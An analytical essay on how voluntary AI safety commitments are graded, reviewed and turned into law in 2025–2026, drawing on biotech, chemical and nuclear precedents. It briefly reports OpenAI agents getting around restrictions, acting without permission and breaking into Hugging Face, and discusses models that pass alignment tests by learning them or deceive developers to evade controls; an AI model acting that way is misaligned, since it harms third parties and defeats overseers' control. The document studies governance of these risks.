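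Those reviewers were grading companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. No company scored above a C+ overall. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, OpenAI's as 2.28 and Google DeepMind's as 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

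The companies' grades for sharing information ranged from B+ to D-. For existential safety, which covers preparation for catastrophic risks from far more capable systems, the best grade was D+ and six of the nine companies failed. As with the White House scores, companies did better at sharing information than at doing the work it was supposed to describe.

The Future of Life Institute's grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises, so a company that promised little and did all of it would still get a poor grade. The choice of areas also reflects the institute's concern with catastrophe. The index is more useful for following a company over time. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the worst performers in the December 2025 edition. By July, the institute had moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from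 fourth to seventh.

### What reviewers found inside Anthropic

METR, the testing non-profit, has gone further than any group that scores companies on their public documents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran in those months at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. Most of METR's later published reviews concern Anthropic, so the public knows much more about how Anthropic's public statements compare with its private ones than it does for the other companies. This may make Anthropic look worse than companies that have let in fewer reviewers.

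In August, Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), in which it argued that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

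This result is discouraging for self-governance, even though the reviewers agreed with the company's conclusion. Anthropic promised the safeguards. Its models' limited capability is temporary, and the company spends most of its money trying to make them more capable.

In the risk report, Anthropic also disclosed that it had discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for misuse involving known chemical and biological weapons, as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). So a company can believe it is keeping a promise and be wrong for most of a year. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company with something to hide would not have reported the gap.

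METR's other reviews examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because very fast progress could leave too little time for safety work. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised the company's previous report on this subject for not adequately supporting its conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the speed-up could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

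Anthropic's public statement was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the private version was much less certain, and readers of the public report alone could not have known that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from models that existed in mid-July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it cited the progress it expected rather than its current models.

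No comparable set of reviews exists for OpenAI, but its own disclosures in 2026 are evidence about its internal controls. The company described a series of incidents in which its agents got around restrictions or acted without permission. Some of these incidents affected other organisations. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about one of them for months before announcing it. Painter (2026), METR's president, testified about such incidents to a Senate subcommittee and stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. At present, policymakers usually get those facts when a company decides to release them.

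### Who controls what the reviewers publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It has compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The six-person team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

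The companies keep some control over what these reviewers can tell the public:

| Review | What the reviewers see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Veto it or redact any part (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR's November reports on Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information |
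| METR's resident team at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Redact material in set categories, but not veto findings |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever each agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

METR could publish its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since helping competitors go faster could increase the danger, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR adds that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers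 have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR did win one useful safeguard, which lets it disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so Anthropic cannot redact in secret. The terms for the resident team are even better, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within one of the agreed categories.

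*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. According to Gyges, an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

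Gyges wrote in September, before METR's two most critical reports on Anthropic. Those reports weaken the charge that friendship would keep the reviewers quiet, but they don't resolve the complaint that the reviewers lack legal authority. A bank that refuses entry to its examiners breaks the law, while Anthropic could end METR's access and break only its own promise. The company seems to recognise the problem, since it has set itself a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

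Even with better access, auditors would face a scientific problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the current talk of verifying and auditing. Companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an outsider could prove false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned to pass such tests during training. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, similarly said that when reviewers use inconsistent methods, their results can't be compared. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but can't yet establish that a model that passes them is safe.

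### What a broken promise costs

NIH could punish scientists by withholding money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. NIH penalised him the following year. He lost grants and gave up his post as head of a division, and other biologists with federal grants could see what had happened to him.

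Nobody can enforce the AI pledges by withholding research grants, because the companies that signed them pay for their own research. A bad record on one pledge also doesn't keep a company out of the next. xAI got an F in the safety index in July 2026, and Musk signed the Joint Commitment on its behalf that September. A company with a poor reputation may lose some customers or recruits, but only if those people keep track of its record and can find a better alternative.

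Contracts bind companies more firmly than voluntary pledges do. A hospital or government department that buys an AI system can write a safety promise into the agreement and sue if the company breaks it, whereas a pledge made at the White House gives the general public no right to sue.

Consumer-protection law covers some of the gap, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false claim about safety practices as deception. Enforcement can be strong but slow. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, without paying a fine. It paid $5 billion in 2019, after the commission accused it of violating that settlement. The commission also needs a promise definite enough to be false. Vague wording such as "advancing privacy," which made companies hard to score, therefore also makes them hard to prosecute.

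Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, noted in October that Anthropic had filed the documents needed to sell shares to the public. A materially false statement in such documents can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so a company has a strong reason to be careful about what it tells shareholders. This may explain some of the precision in Anthropic's November filing, but the company owes this duty of accuracy to people who buy its shares, not to everyone a model might harm.

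Liability for harm reaches further, because it does not depend on what the company promised. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test that July. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such a claim does not need an AI statute. Courts have long asked, in cases involving railways, drugs and leaking dams, whether a defendant should have foreseen a harm and taken reasonable care to prevent it.

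OpenAI could not defeat such a claim merely by showing that its precautions were normal for the industry. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tugs had radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Companies that agree on a weak safety standard therefore cannot count on it to protect them in court. Plaintiffs might even use a stronger standard against them, as evidence of what they knew they ought to do, which gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep public promises vague.

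The suit's claims are still unproven, and a case like this can take years. Liability also applies after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to a defendant. It is poorly suited to the danger that most safety frameworks address, a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. A statute could require every developer to test a model before release, which a court would not normally do.

### The chemical industry's code

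The AI pledges are too recent for anyone to know how companies behave under them over a decade, but an older industry code gives some idea. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose principles and management codes every member had to adopt. In its early years, the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that failed to comply.

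King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government. They weighted emissions by how poisonous each chemical was and adjusted for the size and type of plant. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had also attracted companies that polluted more than others in their line of business.

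King and Lenox think opportunism explains the result. A heavily polluting company gains most from a good label, and if the association never punishes anyone, the company can get the label without changing much. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) support the finding on pollution, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, though, they found that members had considerably fewer accidents. The code may have worked there because companies already had reason to prevent accidents. An explosion does great damage to the plant's owner, whereas steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

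Unlike Responsible Care, the White House AI pledge does not seem to have attracted mainly the worst performers, which is encouraging. The companies that signed first scored better than those that signed later. But King and Lenox could measure chemical companies' actual emissions because a federal law required every large plant to report them, whether or not it belonged to the programme. Wang and colleagues could measure only what AI companies chose to publish, and Responsible Care might have looked like a success if it had been judged that way.

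### The nuclear operators' inspectors

Peer review has worked better in American nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, frightened the industry, and by the end of the year the companies that ran reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant every year or two. INPO keeps the reports confidential but tells the industry's chief executives how each plant did, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know it is badly run. Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a reactor runs, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s.

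The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. In *Hostages of Each Other*, his study of the institute, Rees (1994) argues that the companies cooperated because another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Each operator therefore had a stake in how the worst operator behaved.

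INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this had little effect until a regulator used its power to close the plant. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's recovery plans, and the company's top executives soon left.

The industry's mutual insurer also considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad report cost a company money even if the public never read it. The regulator could see INPO's findings too. Keeping the reports from the public did less damage than it might have, because people with power over the operators knew what the reports contained. By contrast, almost no one who might act on the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report can see it.

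Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident may bring them business as well as unwelcome attention. They also guard the technical knowledge they would have to share for peer review to be useful.

Frontier developers do face an outside threat, as the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. But nuclear operators knew the commission's rules and could see that a well-run plant would stay open, while Anthropic says the letter it received did not explain the danger. Such a threat gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, but that may have little to do with keeping their safety promises.

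## How voluntary rules become law, and whose law they displace

A legislature can turn an unenforceable code into law by copying it and adding penalties. The NIH Guidelines became local law within a year of their release, and states have since done much the same with AI companies' safety frameworks. Self-governance and statute are therefore often stages in one process, although people usually discuss them as alternatives. Once one legislature has adopted voluntary rules, the argument shifts to whether other legislatures may go further.

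### Cambridge and the fear of "Balkanization"

In February 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed the advice of its citizens' review board and made the NIH Guidelines a city ordinance, with the board's additions. The ordinance applied to every institution in the city, including any that took no federal money, so companies in Cambridge had to take precautions that companies in Boston could ignore. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's Cambridge Biohazards Committee visited laboratories and reviewed the containment planned for all proposed experiments.

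Berkeley in California, Princeton in New Jersey and the state of Maryland soon passed their own laws. Fredrickson later described a "Balkanization" of the research as "one of the most serious and extraordinary threats of this period". He feared scientists would face different restrictions in every town. His staff drafted the most modest of the federal bills, a temporary measure meant mainly to override local rules.

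The outcome was milder than he feared, because most of the local laws only required people to follow the NIH Guidelines. Few towns had experts who could write containment rules, so most borrowed NIH's. A detailed voluntary code can keep local laws similar even though no town has to copy it.

### Who wanted a national ceiling in 1977

The committee of federal agencies reviewed the laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous cargo and communicable disease before calling for a statute in March 1977, according to the *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* (Fredrickson, 1977), which the committee's chairman gave to senators. The committee advised Congress to regulate the "production or use" of recombinant DNA instead of research alone, because the exact boundary between research and pilot production was unclear.

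Supporters of a statute disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Zimmerman reported from the House that university administrators lobbied for strong federal preemption, and environmental and public interest groups lobbied against it. Both sides had practical reasons. A city council had halted Harvard's experiments, and the environmental groups had found town councils easier to persuade than NIH.

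The administration's bill, S. 1217, would have barred states and towns from keeping any requirement that differed from the federal ones or added to them, according to the text a government lawyer circulated in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Information Item No. 51*. A state or town could apply for an exemption, but its rule had to be at least as strict as the federal one, and the secretary had to find that local officials would enforce it that strictly. The secretary could not withdraw an exemption unless the rule or its enforcement changed. Kennedy's rewrite simply left local governments free to set stricter rules.

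Under the House interim bill, a local rule could stand only if it was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment. Even a stricter rule could have failed the second condition. Cambridge, for example, wanted laboratories to monitor for escaped organisms. To keep that rule, the city might have had to prove that the federal precautions, written by the best-known experts on the subject, were inadequate without it.

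Zimmerman also explained a difficulty with the bill's definition of recombinant DNA. If the definition left out a type of experiment, local governments could regulate it as they liked. If the definition included the experiment but NIH later exempted it as harmless, federal preemption would still prevent anyone else from regulating it. Zimmerman chose the broad definition for that reason. Under it, a town that disagreed with an NIH exemption could not have imposed its own rules.

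### How private companies came under the rules

The bills failed, mainly because Congress was divided and new evidence had emerged about the risk, so the federal government had to reach private companies another way. The National Library of Medicine states that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies used their existing powers to compel the few private laboratories then using the technique to follow the Guidelines. Howland (1987), in *Regulation for the Deliberate Release of Biotechnology Products*, gives more credit to voluntary compliance, noting that despite NIH's limited authority, people widely believed most institutions had followed the Guidelines.

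Both accounts can be partly right. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its products, so it had a strong reason to follow rules the FDA favoured. A firm making industrial enzymes had less reason to. Nobody seems to have measured compliance among such firms, so it is hard to say more than Howland's "widely believed".

In June 1986 the White House science office confirmed in its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology that existing laws were enough to regulate the field. The FDA would oversee drugs and food, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) microbes used as pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture organisms that might harm plants. These agencies had powers over companies that NIH lacked. The EPA, for example, revoked Advanced Genetic Sciences' permission to test a frost-inhibiting bacterium in a field after learning that the company's scientists had already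 tried it on rooftop trees. The company paid a fine before regaining approval.

The scientists' rules also shaped the agencies' own rules. Howland describes NIH's review procedures as a model for other agencies, and the Department of Agriculture's first draft of research guidelines closely followed the NIH text. By then the Guidelines had influenced a city ordinance, several local laws and a federal department's rules, though Congress had never voted to enact them.

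### What SB 53 takes from the companies

California's SB 53 gave safety frameworks legal force, as Cambridge had done for the Guidelines. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to comply matters most because it makes a company's own promises legally binding.

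The EU took a similar course with its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act imposes the underlying duties on everyone who sells such models in Europe, and signing is the simplest way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

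| Subject | Voluntary practice | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Most leading developers published one | Publish one and follow it | Write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Changes to the framework | At any time, for any reason | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Send the AI Office the new version |
| Report on each new model | Common, but uneven in detail | Publish at release, with a summary of the risk assessments | Send to the AI Office before release |
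| Outside assessment | By private agreement | Explain how the company uses it | Required, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | The company decides whether to tell anyone | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Breaking the rules | Damage to reputation | Up to $1 million per violation | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

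SB 53 leaves the hardest decisions to the companies. A developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the thresholds itself. The law also lets a company weaken its framework. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The law required Anthropic to publish and explain the change, which it would probably have done anyway.

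The new duties go furthest on matters that companies could previously keep private. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for a similar safeguard.

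The rule on incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in would probably count only under another part of the definition. That part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. When a company does report an incident, the public will see only anonymised totals, in an annual document due to begin in January 2027.

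SB 53 also overrides any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot regulate that risk the way Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA research at Harvard.

### How New York came to copy California

New York's RAISE Act shows how a voluntary practice can spread from one statute to another. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments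 with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of the bill with California's text but kept several original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York gave up a ban on releasing a dangerous model because California's text has no such ban.

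New York did add some provisions of its own. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeated violations can cost them up to $3 million. They must also file disclosures with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. That power may be the most important addition, because the office could later require more of frameworks without waiting for the legislature.

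### Attempts to displace state law

While the states were passing these laws, the technology industry and its allies in Washington were trying to stop them. Their first major attempt was a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which supporters put in President Trump's 2025 tax bill. They called it a moratorium, although it would have halted legislation, not research. Last-minute Senate talks shortened the freeze to five years. The campaign group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that even that version would have blocked, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, failed that December when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill was not the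 best place for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

The 1977 recombinant DNA bills would have overridden local rules by making the NIH Guidelines binding on everybody. The proposed freeze offered no federal safety rules in return, so for frontier models it would have left little besides the companies' voluntary commitments. It would have protected self-governance far more effectively than any pledge could.

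Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this objection at each step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, little more than a week after the order.

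The administration's pressure may have had more effect in Colorado. The state had passed an AI law in 2024 aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. Butler's group complained that it removed many of the testing and safety requirements. The suits were probably not the only reason for the change, because Colorado's politicians had argued about the law's cost since it passed. But a state can narrow its law under threat of federal preemption even if the threat has a weak legal basis.

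| Attempt | What it would displace | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in the tax bill | Most state AI laws, for up to ten years | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Clause in the defence bill | State AI laws | Its backers gave up in December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Nothing directly; it orders lawsuits and withholds some broadband money | In force, but it has produced no court ruling |
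| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Laws like Colorado's, if they conflict with federal regulation | Proposed in July 2026 and not yet final |
| Suits over Colorado's AI law | The 2024 law | Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before a ruling |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Some state duties on AI developers | In committee; one sponsor now proposes to protect stricter state laws |

SB 53 therefore remains in force, and RAISE is still due to take effect in January 2027.

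### The federal bills of 2026

The most serious proposals in Congress have come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and, most recently, Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good.

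In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

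The bill takes much of its content from SB 53, including the published framework and the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it would demand more of developers. They would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, write frameworks that meet minimum federal requirements, and have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. Anyone who wants only the strictest rules in the first year should prefer this bill to SB 53.

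The difficulty would come later if the federal rules proved too weak, because California could not add to them and Congress might take decades to return to the subject. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* defends a single national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulation. A patchwork is a real problem when states regulate the same thing in different ways. But New York copied California on frontier safety, much as towns had copied the NIH Guidelines, so state rules in that area differ less than the argument implies. State laws on deepfakes or self-driving cars may differ more, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave those alone.

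Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. In a new summary on 19 November, her office proposes "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. Democrats will control the House from January 2027. The present Congress ends that month, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before then.

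### Industry regulators under government supervision

Some proposals would give industry or private firms a permanent part in enforcing the law. The oldest American model is in the securities business, where since 1938 federal law has let associations of brokers regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main association today is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which nearly all brokers who deal with the public must join and fund. FINRA writes rules, inspects and fines its members, and can expel them. But the SEC approves its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA for failing to do its job.

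Google wants an industry-funded body for AI, which Pielemeier and colleagues identify as the Federal AI Regulation Organization. It would resemble FINRA but be weaker in one respect, because developers would certify their own models, whereas FINRA does not rely on brokers to certify themselves.

Supporters of this arrangement argue that people who know the business write the rules and can revise them quickly, and that the industry bears the cost. They also argue that it avoids the main weakness of a pledge, because a member cannot leave when a rule becomes inconvenient. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked such compulsion in its early years.

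The usual objection is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the businesses it oversees. This happened in the securities industry. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which was supposed to police them but had not. In 1996 the SEC censured the association, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

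That case supports both sides. The industry's regulator was captured, and a government agency with power over that regulator corrected the problem, but only after outsiders had found the evidence in public price data. AI companies publish nothing as revealing as a stock market's prices, so a supervisor would need access to their internal records from the start and enough technical staff to understand them.

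### Licensed private verifiers

A second design relies on private firms that government licenses to inspect developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of it in 2019. Government would set the required result, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the firms would compete to find the best way to achieve it. Officials who could not design a test for dangerous models might still be able to tell whether a firm's tests were working, and could withdraw its licence if they were not.

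California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Companies would have had a reason to volunteer, because certification would have given them a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. But the quality of the certifying bodies would have been especially important, because an injured person could have lost the chance of compensation if a body had certified a model too leniently.

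The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions were adequate. This is harder than the annual audit, which only checks whether the company followed its own framework. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, and as Cotra argued, the science may not yet support such judgements.

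A verifier has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

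Verifiers can be honest if the law changes who chooses and pays them. Anthropic's proposal for federal law includes random assignment. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Trahan's office, adopts only some of the remedies. It forbids a developer to make an annual auditor's pay depend on the results. Licensed verifiers would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften it first. Officials could read the full version and review any redaction they thought too broad. If METR had worked under those terms in November 2026, the public still would not have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from its report, but the government could have.

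The developer would still hire its own verifier. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would have little to fear from the victims. Without that protection few firms might take the work, because no insurer could cover losses on such a scale. To address concerns about independence, the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry. That would help expose capture, but assigning verifiers to developers at random would do more to prevent it.

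### A minimum or a maximum

A voluntary code can become a minimum that other legislatures may later add to, or a maximum that blocks anything stricter. The NIH Guidelines were a minimum in Cambridge, because the city adopted them and then added monitoring. SB 53 is a minimum for New York, which copied it and shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, but a maximum for California's cities.

The two versions of the FRONTIER Act would treat the same state law differently. Suppose Illinois required developers to report every critical incident within 24 hours. Under the July text, the federal limit of 72 hours would override the Illinois rule. Under Trahan's November proposal, the Illinois rule would stand, and the federal rule would replace California's 15-day rule.

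Some cases would be harder. A state might require companies to report incidents within 24 hours but define an incident so narrowly that they seldom had to report one. Someone would have to decide whether that law was more protective overall. S. 1217 gave a similar decision to a cabinet secretary, and the House bill of 1978 also required that a local rule be necessary. If a future statute gave the decision to an administration that had set up a task force to attack state AI laws, the administration could refuse to recognize stricter state laws as more protective, which would turn the federal minimum into a maximum.

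It also matters whether following the code protects a company from other legal claims. A certificate under SB 813 would have provided that protection in court, even if the legislature had remained free to pass stricter rules.

If Congress enacted the four steps in the Joint Commitment and let states add to them, every state would have a minimum standard of audits and board oversight. If Congress instead barred states from regulating the same subject, six companies would have helped write the safety rules that apply to them, and only Congress could make those rules stricter.
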